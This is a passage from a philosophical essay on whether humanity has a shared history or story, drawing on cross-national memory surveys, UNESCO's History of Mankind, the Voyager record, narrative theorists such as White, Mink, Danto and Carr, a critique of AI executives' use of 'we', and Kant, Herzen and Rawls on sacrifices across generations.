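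The method probably exaggerates this. Before naming events, the students had to name five important people born in the last thousand years, which may have made them think of recent history. Nobody knows in which year farming began, so it may not have seemed like an event. But students named events from ancient civilisations no more often than prehistoric ones. The top ten events on the Indian list were all from the twentieth century or later, and the earliest on the Chinese list were the Industrial Revolution, colonisation and the Opium War. Liu and colleagues suggest that students remember the founding of their state rather than of their civilisation. None of the twelve countries was in Africa, but students in Cape Verde and Mozambique later gave similar answers, with more about colonisation and independence.

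People can also list the same historical events but disagree about what they meant. Polish students gave the Second World War an average rating of 1.3, while Russian students gave it 4.0, the midpoint of the scale. Ukrainians rated the fall of the Soviet Union at 6.7 and Russians at 4.4.

People seem to agree more about disasters. *“Heroes” and “Villains” of World History across Cultures* (Hanke, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier survey in which students in thirty countries rated forty events. Students everywhere had similar ideas about which events were calamities, such as the world wars. They agreed less about progress, such as the Moon landing, and a good deal less about struggles against oppression, such as the abolition of slavery. Victoria University of Wellington's *World History Survey* concludes that cultures' shared view of world history is a view of what was bad. People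 may need more than this for a common story, because they can agree that an event was terrible and still disagree about where humanity was heading.

Hanke and colleagues asked 6,902 students in 37 countries to rate forty historical figures. Albert Einstein was rated highest, at 6.11 out of 7, and Adolf Hitler lowest, at 1.76. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in ratings of Einstein and Isaac Newton, compared with 27 per cent for Saddam Hussein. So students from different countries agreed more about scientists than about some of the villains. Perhaps science is the part of the past that people most easily regard as belonging to all humanity.

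In another survey, *We Made History* (2018), Zaromb, Liu and colleagues asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what their country had contributed to world history, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The national averages added up to 1,156 per cent, although the survey left out most of the world's countries. Singal (2018) reports in *“National narcissism” is rife, finds survey of 35 countries* that the highest estimates came from Russia (60.8 per cent), Britain (54.6) and India (53.9). The lowest came from Switzerland (11.3) and Norway (12.3). The students came from only one university in each country, so these averages may not be typical of their nations.

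*National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* objects that the students may not have thought all countries' shares should add up to 100. They also had no option to say they didn't know. Zaromb and colleagues concede that the question was deliberately vague. Contributions can also overlap. If it takes two people to push a car out of the mud, both can truthfully say that it wouldn't have moved without them.

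A narrower question gave a similar result. According to WashU's *National narcissism rears its head in study of WWII*, people in Russia, the United States and Britain estimated their own countries' shares of the Allied victory at 75, 54 and 51 per cent, a total of 180 per cent. Adding five more Allied countries brought the total to about 300 per cent. PsyPost's *Study finds people overestimate their own country's contribution to World War II* quotes one of the researchers, Henry Roediger, as saying that Russians and Americans had profoundly different views about the war's major events and who won it. People in the nine other countries generally shared the American view.

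These totals are weaker evidence against a common human story than they seem. When Americans estimated their own state's share of the history of the United States, the averages for the fifty states added up to about 900 per cent. Couples' estimates of their own shares of the housework also tend to add up to more than 100 per cent. People know their own part best and overrate it, which they can do within a story they share. The disagreement over whether the Soviet collapse was good news is stronger evidence against a common story, because it concerns what the story was about.

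A person might also identify with humanity without knowing much history. In 2012 the psychologists Sam McFarland, Matthew Webb and Derek Brown published a scale for measuring how strongly people identify with humanity. People answer each of its nine questions about their community, their country and people all over the world. One question is how close they feel to each group. Another is how often they use the word "we" to refer to it, which is almost a test of Carr's theory. People who scored high for all humanity cared more about human rights and knew more about humanitarian problems abroad.

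Many people identify with humanity in this way. In a 2016 GlobeScan poll of 18 countries for the BBC World Service, 51 per cent of people said they saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country, and 43 per cent said the opposite. But none of the nine questions on McFarland's scale mentions the past. Someone could get the top score by caring about everyone alive today while feeling no connection with the people who painted caves 30,000 years ago. The scale measures concern for humanity in the dictionary sense, but the protagonist of a story has to persist through its events.

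### Two attempts to speak for humanity

After the Second World War, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, set out to produce a history of all humanity. Its first director-general, the biologist Julian Huxley, wanted it to focus on science and culture rather than wars and politics. An international commission oversaw the work, and the six volumes of *History of Mankind* appeared between 1963 and 1976.

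The commission chose the authors, nearly all of whom were European or American. The main exception was the Indian historian K. M. Panikkar, who wrote the volume on the twentieth century with two others. The commission sent drafts to outside scholars and to UNESCO's national commissions, which represented its member states, but nobody consulted ordinary people. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule when the work began. Taiwan held China's seat at UNESCO until 1971, so mainland China, with more than a fifth of the world's people, had no official say.

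The scholars who did see the drafts disagreed with them, often on political grounds. The Soviet Union had joined UNESCO in 1954, and its historians objected to much of what Western authors wrote. The editors printed many objections in notes and left the main text unchanged. In the twentieth-century volume, the authors and Soviet critics argue throughout the notes about matters such as communism and capitalism.

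Printing the objections was more honest than hiding them and showed readers that experts disagreed, but the notes left the conflicts unresolved. If the minutes of Ana's cooperative recorded that half its members thought it was a business and half thought it was a charity, we would learn a good deal about the members but not what the cooperative took itself to be. In 1978 UNESCO's member states decided on a new version, partly because the first looked too European. It had seven volumes, the last published in 2008.

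In 1977 NASA launched the two Voyager spacecraft, each carrying a gold-plated copper record with a message for any aliens that might find it. NASA asked the astronomer Carl Sagan to choose the record's contents. He worked with Frank Drake, Ann Druyan, Timothy Ferris, Jon Lomberg and Linda Salzman Sagan, and they had only a few months. They chose more than a hundred pictures, greetings in 55 languages and 27 pieces of music, three of them by Bach. They consulted specialists, including the folk music collector Alan Lomax, who pressed them to include more music from outside Europe. Most of the greetings came from people they could find at or near Cornell University, where Sagan taught. NASA had final approval and rejected a photograph of a naked man and a pregnant woman.

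The record includes a telling of the human story, a sequence of sounds about twelve minutes long. It starts with volcanoes and thunder, followed by animals, footsteps, the first tools, a blacksmith, a train and the launch of a Saturn V rocket. The team decided to leave out war, although the sequence includes a low pass by an F-111, an American bomber. Almost half the events that the students in Liu's survey named were wars or other violence, so the record omits much of what they considered most important in world history.

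The team had a good reason to omit war, since pictures of it might have looked like a threat. But a group does not come to terms with its crimes by leaving them out when it introduces itself to strangers. For example, the record includes a greeting that Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim gave on behalf of the United Nations, whose member states represented almost all the people on Earth. In 1986 journalists revealed that he had concealed his wartime service with German forces that committed atrocities in the Balkans.

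Sagan's team narrated humanity's story well, with care and affection, and many people have loved the Voyager record they made. But on Carr's account, their telling would be humanity's self-interpretation only if the rest of humanity accepted it as the story of a "we", and in 1977 most people had never heard of it.

### Can a few people interpret the past for everyone?

Someone could reply that this asks more of humanity than we ask of nations. In any country, a few historians, politicians and teachers do most of the interpreting, and the rest argue with them or don't listen. *Social representations of Canadian history*, for example, describes a survey in which history teachers rated the significance of 100 events. French-speaking teachers tended to emphasise European colonisation, political upheaval and events in Quebec, while English-speaking teachers were more concerned with Indigenous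 peoples, migration and social history. If Canada can interpret its own past despite these differences, humanity might be able to as well.

Carr can accept much of this reply. He requires members to accept the story, but he also thinks a community never fully overcomes the conflicts among its members. *Narratives and the Member's Perspective* argues that theories like his still rely too heavily on consensus. It cites the sociologist Gary Alan Fine, who describes social movements as bundles of narratives. Some members know only a few of the stories, and some movements have no central story. The linguist Charlotte Linde found that employees of an insurance company differed in how they interpreted its past, even though the company had an official story about its founder.

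The paper proposes that people can also feel that they belong together by answering one story with another. At a meeting of Alcoholics Anonymous, a newcomer may describe losing his job through drink, and an older member may reply with a similar story about her marriage. The newcomer learns that he isn't alone, and he may come to see his own experience as what the group calls hitting rock bottom. Members can feel that they belong together in this way without anyone telling the story of Alcoholics Anonymous as a whole.

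Humanity easily passes this test, because a woman in Manila can describe losing her house in a typhoon and a man in Texas can reply that he lost his in a hurricane. They may well feel that they have something important in common as human beings. But although their exchange connects them, it is about two houses, and it gives neither of them a view of what humanity has been through, let alone gives humanity one. Such exchanges explain how people can feel that they belong to humanity better than they explain how humanity could interpret its own past.

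The comparison with Canada also leaves out Canada's ability to take a position on its past and act on it, even when Canadians disagree. In June 2008 the prime minister, Stephen Harper, apologised in the House of Commons for the residential schools, which about 150,000 Indigenous children had attended, many of them taken from their families. Some Canadians thought the apology inadequate and others thought it unnecessary, but it was still Canada's apology because Harper had the authority to make it. A commission then spent years collecting testimony from former pupils, and the government paid compensation.

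The nearest humanity has come to judging its own past may be the United Nations conference against racism at Durban in 2001. Most of the world's governments adopted its declaration, which acknowledged that slavery and the slave trade are a crime against humanity and should always have been so. But the American and Israeli delegations had walked out over how the drafts treated Israel, and the governments that stayed were speaking for their states, so nobody there could apologise on humanity's behalf. It is also hard to see to whom humanity could apologise, since the victims belonged to it as much as the slave traders did.

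Religion offers a better case for a shared story. Christians, Muslims and Jews make up more than half of the world's population, and their traditions trace all human beings to Adam and Eve. This is a story about humanity as a whole, and people have used it to explain why they work, suffer and die. It is much closer than UNESCO's volumes to the kind of practical story Carr has in mind. Taken literally, though, it fails Schechtman's reality constraint, because genetic evidence rules out a single first couple as the only ancestors of everyone alive. Many believers don't take it literally. The three traditions also disagree about what happened next, including whether God became a man, and billions of other people have different stories or none.

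Only part of a person interprets her past, so we might ask why an interpretation of humanity's past would need universal acceptance. Ana didn't use her knees to decide that the bankruptcy had taught her caution, but her decision changed what all of her did, including how often she walked to the bank. Similarly, when the Latter-day Saints' leaders disavowed the old explanations, the church could stop teaching them. UNESCO's contributors had no such connection with humanity. Even if they had all agreed that war was humanity's great mistake, nobody would have been any more bound to stop fighting.

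This connection could grow stronger. Schools everywhere might one day teach similar history, and a world assembly might draw conclusions from it that governments had to follow. Starting late would not rule humanity out, since Little's being was over 800 when it began its autobiography. But that being had lived through the earlier centuries, whether or not it remembered them. Humanity may be more like the convert in Lagos. She can adopt the trek as part of her own history, and it may change how she lives, but she did not go hungry on the plains in 1856. If humanity becomes a subject only when people begin to tell its story together, then humanity did not go hungry in the Ice Age, although many people did.

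## Is the human story found in events or made by those who tell it?

Sagan's team left war out of the human story they sent into space, while the students in Liu's survey filled theirs with it, though both groups were choosing from the same past. If people choose what goes into the human story and where it ends, perhaps people, rather than the events, give it its shape.

From Earth, the bright stars of Orion look like a hunter, but they lie at very different distances, and someone elsewhere in the galaxy would see no hunter. We can enjoy the figure without thinking that the stars are any better for it. If humanity's rise from the caves to the Moon is like this, its value lies in how it is told. The value claim would then be wrong, because it says that history itself is better for having a certain shape. Knutzen's example of an unseen chain of lights raises the question of whether a pattern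 can matter when nobody sees it, but the pattern must at least exist.

### Eight events, three plots

We can plot the same eight events as progress, as decline or as no story at all.

| Event | Progress | Decline | No story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1492: Columbus reaches the Caribbean | Two parts of humanity meet after millennia apart | Conquest and disease kill most people in the Americas | Columbus thought the Earth was much smaller than it is |
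| 1769: James Watt patents an improved steam engine | Cheaper steam power begins to replace muscle | Factories will burn more and more coal | A university had asked Watt to repair a model engine |
| 1833: Britain's Parliament votes to end slavery in most of its empire | About 800,000 people will go free | (left out) | A recent reform had cost many defenders of slavery their seats |
| 1909: Fritz Haber makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air | Artificial fertiliser will feed billions | The same process will supply explosives for two world wars | A rival chemist had criticised Haber's measurements |
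| 1945: The United States drops atomic bombs on two Japanese cities | The deadliest war in history ends | One bomb can now destroy a city | Poor visibility over Kokura sent the second bomber to Nagasaki |
| 1969: Two Americans walk on the Moon | People set foot on another world | A man who built missiles for Hitler led the rocket's design | President Kennedy had wanted a race his country could win |
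| 1989: East Germany opens the Berlin Wall | East Germans win their freedom without a war | Life expectancy in Russia soon falls sharply | An official announced new travel rules too early |
| 2024: The world is more than 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, for the first full calendar year | (left out) | Coal, oil and gas have heated the whole planet | El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, added to the heat |

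Everything in the table is true, so we can't decide which column to believe by checking the facts. The optimist and the pessimist each leave out one awkward event, but their stories differ more because they describe the other events differently. For example, "the war ends" and "one bomb can now destroy a city" both accurately describe August 1945.

Where the list ends matters just as much. If it stops in 1989, Watt's engine begins a long rise in wealth and freedom. If it continues to 2024, the engine also begins the planet's warming. Someone writing in 2090, if emissions had stopped and temperatures had started to fall, might describe 2024 as the crisis before the recovery.

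Somebody had to select the accidents in the last column too, although it may look like what remains when we stop telling stories. Large changes can come about through many unrelated accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Rome may have fallen this way, through troubles such as supplying armies in the German winter, population pressure in Egypt and a run of inept commanders in Gaul. But the entry for 1833 leaves out two things that were connected to the vote: decades of campaigning against slavery, and the revolt of tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica less than two years earlier. A person who denies that history has any plot can hide such connections as easily as an optimist can hide the warming.

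The historian Hayden White called the choice of a plot "emplotment". In *Metahistory* (1973) he argued that historians turn the record into one of four kinds of story: romance, in which a hero triumphs; comedy, in which conflicts end in reconciliation; tragedy, in which people learn their limits from a downfall; and satire, in which people never master their world. Jules Michelet wrote the French Revolution as a romance, and Alexis de Tocqueville saw the same period as a tragedy. White thought historians could not choose between these plots on the basis of evidence.

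The plot also depends on who the main character is. In 1521 Spanish soldiers and thousands of Tlaxcalans, a neighbouring people, captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. This was a catastrophe for the city's inhabitants but a victory over an old enemy for the Tlaxcalans. A historian who makes humanity the main character still has to decide whether to treat the city's fall as a victory or a defeat.

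White later accepted a limit on this freedom, granting in a 1992 essay that we could appeal to the facts to reject a comic or pastoral account of the Third Reich. A comedy ends in reconciliation, which was impossible with the people the Nazis had killed. If calling something a comedy implies that a reconciliation took place, then plots make claims that evidence can contradict, and historians don't choose them by taste alone. The evidence still allows several plots for most large events, including those in the table.

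### Are there untold stories?

Mink (2024), in *Forma Narrativa como um Instrumento Cognitivo*, the Portuguese translation of a 1978 essay, argues that people assume the past contains a finished story that historians only have to write down, though hardly anyone says so. He traces the assumption to the idea of universal history, which held that all human events belong to one story with one central theme and was most influential in the late eighteenth century. In May 1789, less than two months before the French Revolution began, the poet Friedrich Schiller told an audience at Jena that only universal history could explain how Europe had reached a lasting peace.

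Mink observes that no surprise could refute universal history, because its supporters could always fit the surprise into the plan. Kant expected history to lead to a federation of nations and was prepared to count any number of wars as steps towards it. If such a story existed, most people would have died without any way of knowing what their lives meant. Mink compares them to Rosencrantz and Guildenstern, the minor characters in *Hamlet* who are gone before the ending.

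Mink gives three reasons for denying that the past is an untold story. The first is that two stories cannot be joined without becoming a new one. If the past were an untold story, we should be able to combine true histories of it as we can combine two lists of dates. But if Ana's daughter joins the story of the first bakery to the story of the cooperative, the bankruptcy stops being an ending and becomes the middle of a new story, which replaces the other two. Mink makes the same point about Sophocles' trilogy about Oedipus and his family. If the trilogy were a single play, its parts would be acts and not plays.

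Mink also asks what it takes for a story to be true as a whole. A chronicle is a series of statements joined by "and then", and it is true if each statement is true. A historian who tells a story also claims that the events amounted to something, such as a success or a failure. Mink thinks evidence can settle particular facts and how they are related, but not which combination of those relations to present.

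In *Knowledge and Narrative*, Van den Akker compares two recent histories. José Carlos de la Puente Luna's book about Andean travellers to the Spanish court puts the beginnings of the modern, connected world in the sixteenth century, while Timothy Brook's *Vermeer's Hat* puts the beginning of the global world in the seventeenth. No trained historian would look for a document to show which date is right, because each "beginning" makes sense only as part of the book's account of what began.

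Mink's last reason is that the past does not come already divided into events. A war consists of battles, which consist of the actions of individual soldiers. The French Revolution can be a single event in one book and thousands of events in another. Mink concludes that we get events by abstracting them from stories, so the past can't contain a story made out of them.

This last argument proves less than he wants. Geographers can disagree about whether a ridge is one mountain or two without doubting that the rock was there before they arrived. Connections between events can likewise exist before anyone describes them. Whether Ana's bookkeeping helped the cooperative survive depends on how facts are related, and Mink agrees that evidence can settle such questions. If connections like this are enough to make a story, there can be untold stories. Mink, however, uses "story" for something closer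 to a telling, as Lamarque does with "narrative".

But Mink's argument does count against the idea that the past has one correct arrangement. History contains an enormous number of connections, and nothing in it marks some as the main plot and the rest as background.

### Why an unfinished history has no settled plot

The philosopher Arthur Danto showed that we often describe events by what happened later. The sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have known this in 1618, because it also refers to the war's end in 1648. Danto calls this a narrative sentence, one that refers to two events at different times and describes the earlier in terms of the later. In another of his examples, which van den Akker discusses, Jones plants a prize-winning rose, but anyone watching at the time sees only a man planting a rose.

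Danto also imagines an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that is happening and records it accurately as it happens. On 28 December 1856 the Chronicler could have recorded the birth of a boy called Woodrow Wilson in Virginia, but not the birth of the twenty-eighth president of the United States, although both descriptions are true of the same event. Even a perfect record of this kind would therefore leave historians with much to do.

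Narrative sentences don't make history a matter of opinion. Whether Jones's rose won a prize doesn't depend on who tells the story, and later events don't change what happened in 1618. But as time goes on, more descriptions of the past become true, so nobody can yet give a complete account of what any past event led to.

Ord's claim that humanity is in its infancy is about the present, but its truth depends on the future in the same way. If humanity dies out in 2100, then 2020, when Ord wrote, was within the last 0.03 per cent of its existence. Ord could reply that humanity had died in infancy, as a baby can. But we say this of a baby because we know how long people usually live. The nearest equivalent for humanity is the typical lifespan of a species, which is a poor guide for a species that might settle other planets.

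Extinction would put an end to human events, but it would also leave no people to tell the story. The difficulty would remain even if alien historians arrived later, because they would know the last row of the table and could still fill in all three columns. An ending limits which narrative sentences can be true, but it doesn't determine which of them matter most.

### Do people already live in plots?

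Carr rejects Mink's view that events take narrative form only when someone tells them. He argues that action already has a beginning, a middle and an end. When Ana enrols in a bookkeeping course, she sees it as a step towards owning a business. Carr thinks people are "constantly striving" to see their own actions from a storyteller's position, and that historians extend and refine this view.

Van den Akker replies with an example from the *Odyssey*. While Odysseus and his son Telemachus are fighting the men who have taken over their house, Telemachus fetches weapons and leaves the storeroom door open, and their enemies arm themselves. The poet can describe Telemachus as arming the enemy because the poet knows what happened next, but Telemachus could not have understood his action that way at the time. People may try to take the storyteller's position, but they don't know what will happen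 next.

Carr and van den Akker describe different kinds of connection. Ana's plan connected the course to the business before anyone told her story, and Carr is right that a historian would discover this connection. Nobody planned the connection between the open door and the armed men, though it was just as real. Carr can therefore defend plots that follow people's intentions, and perhaps those of communities that think of their past as their own.

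Very little of humanity's story as a species followed anyone's intentions. Puente Luna's Andean travellers went to Spain to seek justice and rewards. In his account, they also helped create an early modern empire, though van den Akker notes that none of them set out to do so. The people who planted wheat, sailed west or burned coal were also following their own plans. Carr's argument shows that history is full of stories people were already living, but not that humanity as a whole was living one.

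Whether the story is found or made matters when several plots fit the facts. A person can choose among faithful accounts of her own life, as Rosati recommends, but nobody has the authority to choose for humanity.

### Who is "we"?

Some critics of the human story object less to its plot than to having humanity as its main character. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that "there is no history of mankind", only many histories of different aspects of human life. He thought schools taught the history of political power, much of it crime and mass murder, as if it were the history of the world. A real history of mankind, he argued, would have to include everyone's hopes, struggles and sufferings, and nobody could write it.

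Humanity could have a story even if nobody could write it, just as Ana had a life even though nobody could record every moment of it. Popper's complaint about power is harder to answer, because someone who calls the fate of kings and armies "our story" has already decided whose lives count. Popper also thought that history has no meaning but that people can give it one by choosing aims worth fighting for, such as a free society. On this view, people make history more meaningful by what they do, and finding a plot in the past is not enough.

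The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard asked in the 1980s whether we can still arrange events into a universal history of humanity, and who this "we" is. A speaker who says "we" includes his listeners, and often many others who never hear him. In stories of emancipation, everyone eventually joins the "we" and becomes free. Lyotard thought events had discredited these stories. Communist parties, for example, claimed to lead the workers towards freedom, but in East Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956 workers rose against communist governments.

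Those risings were good evidence against one story, because its supposed heroes rejected the role. They don't show that every use of "we" must fail. A speaker who says "we are all descended from people who lived in Africa" includes billions of people without their permission, and still says something true. Permission matters more when the speaker says what "we" want or where "we" are going.

Climate change led the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty to take the human species more seriously as a subject. In a 2009 essay, he argued that humans have become a geological force, so historians need to think about what the species as a whole has done. But he denied that anyone experiences being a species. A farmer in Bangladesh experiences a flood, and has to learn from science that the flood is part of something humanity is doing to the planet.

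This is an objection to treating humanity's history as something humanity lives through, as Ana lived through her bankruptcy. The species can still have a true history, which can include the milkmaid Sarah Nelmes, who helped to end smallpox without experiencing herself as doing so. Chakrabarty thought that a shared sense of catastrophe might still give people a kind of universal history, without the confident "we" of earlier ones.

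### How humanity became the main character

Simon (2018), in *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, explains how humanity became the main character of history. According to the historian Reinhart Koselleck, German speakers in the late eighteenth century began to use *Geschichte*, previously a plural word, for history as a single whole. Simon reasons that a single history needed a single main character. Kant gave humanity that role when he argued that human beings could fully develop their reason only as a species. Hegel then described a history in which people gradually learned that everyone is free. In his account, people in the ancient East knew only that one person was free, and the Greeks and Romans knew that some were.

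Simon observes that in these theories humanity is not yet united, and history is the process that will unite it. For Marx, class struggle would end in a classless society. But a protagonist has to exist throughout its story, as Ana did before she opened the first bakery, and a united humanity would exist only at the end. So the philosophers were describing many peoples and classes, and what they hoped these would become.

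From the 1970s scholars increasingly asked who had been left out of the human story. Christina Crosby argued that nineteenth-century writers had made "man" the subject of history by placing women outside it. Ashis Nandy worried about almost the opposite, that the modern idea of history had forced historical thinking on people in India and elsewhere who had understood the past in other ways. Historians can respond to Crosby by writing about women, but writing about more people would not answer Nandy, because he wanted alternatives to history, and a longer history of humanity would only extend what he objected to.

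Simon sees a different challenge in transhumanism, which aims to use technology to overcome basic human limits. Transhumanists often present themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment. Simon replies that Enlightenment thinkers wanted to develop human abilities, while transhumanists want to create beings whose abilities surpass ours. He argues that if those beings replaced us, no single subject would persist from our era to theirs, so no coherent story could cover both eras.

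This goes too far. Biologists tell a coherent story about how some dinosaurs gave rise to birds, although no single animal or species lasts from beginning to end. Such a story could continue past humanity, and Simon's argument shows only that humanity could not be its protagonist throughout.

He also notices the paradox that the prospect of being replaced leads people to speak of humanity as one, just when critics had taught them to doubt that it is. This resembles Chakrabarty's hope that catastrophe might create a common history. But people can share a danger without sharing a past, as guests in a burning hotel do, and they may have nothing in common once the danger is over.

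### A "we" with something to sell

Talk of a common future also gives people a chance to speak for everyone. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines two essays by the heads of competing AI companies: *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) by Sam Altman of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) by Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

Altman presents the Intelligence Age as the next in a series after the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age. He writes that after thousands of years of discovery "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into chips that can run AI. Barkett points out that this "we" covers all of humanity across all of history, although particular companies and investors decided to build these systems. He argues that both essays use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for the firm, without marking the change. Neither author discusses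 his company's revenue or its competitors.

Amodei writes that simple moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, which is "where humanity was already headed", and that AI helps it get there sooner. Barkett objects that such stories make commercial decisions look like the next step in history. Altman's and Amodei's essays often present people in poor countries as beneficiaries, but not as people who help decide what to build. In these stories, a few firms help shape events, while most of humanity receives the benefits.

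Barkett's evidence is a close reading of two essays. It cannot show whether readers accepted this "we", and Barkett does not claim it does. Barkett also concedes that the similarities between the essays may partly come from imitation or from pressures in a shared market. Speakers who stand to gain from a claim can still be right. A company that profits from a vaccine may truthfully say that it works, and people in poor countries might well benefit from AI even if nobody consulted them.

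A better reason to doubt Amodei's plot comes from Danto. Whether humanity was headed for democracy depends on whether it gets there. Amodei hedges by calling the movement toward democracy at least a statistical tendency. Historians could look for such a tendency in the past, but they could not find the destination there. A reader who already believes in the destination assumes, as Schiller's audience did, that the story exists and that someone has seen how it ends.

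### Chosen, false or worthless

These arguments support different conclusions about the plot of human history: that it is chosen, that it is false, or that it has no value. White and Mink give good reasons to believe that it is chosen, at least at the scale of the whole species. But a chosen plot need not be false. Ana's daughter chose to leave the divorce out of her speech, and everything she said was true.

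A plot is false when it depends on a connection that did not hold. Watt's engine helped bring about the coal burning that warmed the planet, so a pessimist can truthfully link 1769 to 2024. An optimist could not truthfully say that millions of people endured slavery so that others could learn the value of freedom, because nobody arranged their suffering for that purpose. The optimist's plot would also be false if it implied that everyone shared in the progress, since most of the Taíno, the people of the islands Columbus reached, were dead within a few decades of meeting him.

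A story's value can also be independent of its truth. People may benefit from writing a hero's journey even if it doesn't fit their lives, and a true story, such as that of the bridge at Mostar, may have no value of its own.

Whether a plot we choose can have value depends on where the value lies. If it lies in particular connections between events, our choices don't affect it. Jenner's experiment contributed to the end of smallpox whether or not a history of the world includes it. If the value lies in the shape of history as a whole, the table presents a real problem, because the same events form a rising plot in one column and a falling plot in another.

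A defender of the value claim could answer that history gets better in some respects and worse in others, as a person's health may improve while her marriage fails. That is probably true, but it leaves us with many rises and falls instead of one story. Someone who calls the whole a success must still decide how to weigh the people Haber's fertiliser fed against the people his explosives killed.

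## Can later success redeem the suffering of people who died before it?

In history, the losses and the gains usually belong to different people. Haber's fertiliser mostly fed people other than those his explosives killed. Ana, by contrast, could weigh her bankruptcy against the cooperative's success because both happened to her.

Suppose instead that Ana dies at thirty, a few years after losing the first bakery. Decades later her great-niece Marta finds the account books, sees what went wrong and founds a cooperative that does well. The bankruptcy is still a lesson that led to a success, so the events are connected much as they were before. We can say that some good came of Ana's ruin, but it is much harder to say that things turned out well for her. Velleman thinks later success can redeem bad years by changing their meaning, but in his examples the same person lives through both.

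Later success redeems someone's suffering, as I use the word here, only if it makes that person's own life better as a whole. It need not make up for everything they went through, but benefiting other people isn't enough.

### Five generations

Many people prefer a life with welfare of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive periods to one with the same numbers in reverse. These numbers could instead represent the welfare of five successive generations that are equally large and never overlap.

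| History | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Falling | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Flatter | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Rising and Falling both contain one generation at each level. If you had to live in one of them without knowing which generation you would belong to, you would have the same chance of each level in both. Glasgow's idea that it is bad to be worse off than you used to be gives no reason to prefer Rising either, because nobody in Falling, even at level 1, used to be better off.

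Some of the preference for Rising probably comes from details we add to the numbers. Parents like to see their children do better than they did, and people in a declining society may envy their ancestors. We may also assume that a sixth generation would reach level 6, but that reason for preferring Rising disappears if a comet kills everyone after the fifth.

We may also be imagining how the rise came about. We would admire the generations in Rising if each had drained marshes and built schools for the next, but there would be nothing to admire if the rise came from a run of good weather. The first generation lives at level 1 in either case.

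The choice between Rising and Flatter shows more clearly why it matters whether the same person lives through both the hard start and the better finish. A woman planning her own life might accept a harder start for a better finish, since she would be there to enjoy it. Between generations, choosing Rising over Flatter takes a point from the people who have least and gives it to the people who have most. Someone could still think that Rising has the better shape and that this improves the world, but the people who have least would get nothing from it.

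### Kant's building and Herzen's caryatids

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant calls it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones. He compares their work to laying the foundations of a building that only the last generation has the luck to live in, and adds that they worked on it "unintentionally".

Kant found it puzzling but necessary that earlier generations labor for the benefit of later ones. He argued that reason develops by trial and practice, and that one person would have to live far too long to develop it fully. Its full development therefore takes a long series of generations, each passing on what it has learned. He regarded the species as immortal, although each of its members dies.

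If nature has such a purpose, this explains why the builders and the residents have to be different people, but not what the builders get out of it. Kant also says that nature wanted man to work his own way up from barbarity, so that he alone would have the credit for his happiness. If "man" were one long-lived individual, he would have earned what he enjoyed. But earlier generations did most of the work and died before they could enjoy the result.

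The Russian writer Alexander Herzen protested more fiercely in *From the Other Shore*, his book about the failed revolutions of 1848. In a passage that *Alexander Herzen's radical liberalism* (2022) quotes at length, a speaker asks who people are working for if progress is the goal, and whether we want to "condemn all human beings alive to-day to the sad role of caryatids". Caryatids are the stone women who hold up parts of Greek temples. Here they support a floor for other people to dance on. The speaker also compares people to galley slaves who drag a barge through the mud, with "progress in the future" written on its bows.

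The speaker complains first that the people who hold up the floor never get to dance, and second that progress has no end, so there is always as much left to do as at the start and nobody ever dances. He says a goal should be closer and should at least include the labourer's wage or pleasure in the work. The second complaint doesn't apply to a goal like ending smallpox, which people reached by 1980. The first still applies, because many people who suffered along the way died before then.

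*The Invisible Future* (2025), a blog post about the book, points out that Herzen gives these lines to an unnamed character in a dialogue. Readers often take the passage as a plea against sacrificing living people to a distant ideal, but the same character expects a revolution that will destroy the innocent along with the guilty and leave the educated minority worse off. He takes such losses as proof that each phase of history is "an aim achieved, not a means". On this view, a generation's life has its own worth and doesn't need successors to justify it. This is reassuring about lives that went well, but it also means that nothing in the future can make up for lives that were mostly miserable.

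### Rawls on fairness and the separateness of persons

John Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total satisfaction, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person may reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Utilitarianism applies the same reasoning to a society, accepting losses for some members when others gain more, even though the people who lose are not the people who gain. This can seem natural if we imagine a perfectly sympathetic spectator who feels everyone's desires as his own and tries to satisfy as many of them as possible, but such a spectator fuses many people into one.

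He thinks the mistake is even worse between generations. If investing now would make a large future population much richer, achieving the greatest total might require poor people to make heavy sacrifices for descendants who will be far better off.

Yet Rawls does not accept the complaints of Kant and Herzen. He had read in an essay by Isaiah Berlin that Herzen saw a kind of "chronological unfairness" in human development, since later people profit from earlier labour without bearing the same burden. Rawls calls such feelings natural but "misplaced", because economic benefits can only flow forwards in time, and what nobody can change is neither just nor unjust. He thinks justice still applies between generations, because people can decide how much to save for their successors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that the lack of direct reciprocity can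 make justice seem not to apply between distant generations at all.

To find a fair rule for saving, Rawls asks what people would agree to if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. They would want earlier generations to have saved, but wouldn't ask too much of poor generations, in case their own was poor. Once a society had secured just institutions, it would no longer have to add to its savings. Every generation except perhaps the first would gain from such a rule. He also denies that the final stage alone gives the process its meaning, since no generation exists for the sake of another.

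This is a good answer to the complaint that history is unfair as such. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that the caryatids never dance, because a fair savings rule could still leave the first generation hungry and give them no share in what followed. The direction of time also excuses only what nobody could have changed. Nobody can send food back to a past famine, but people living at the time may have been able to send some, and nobody had to keep slaves.

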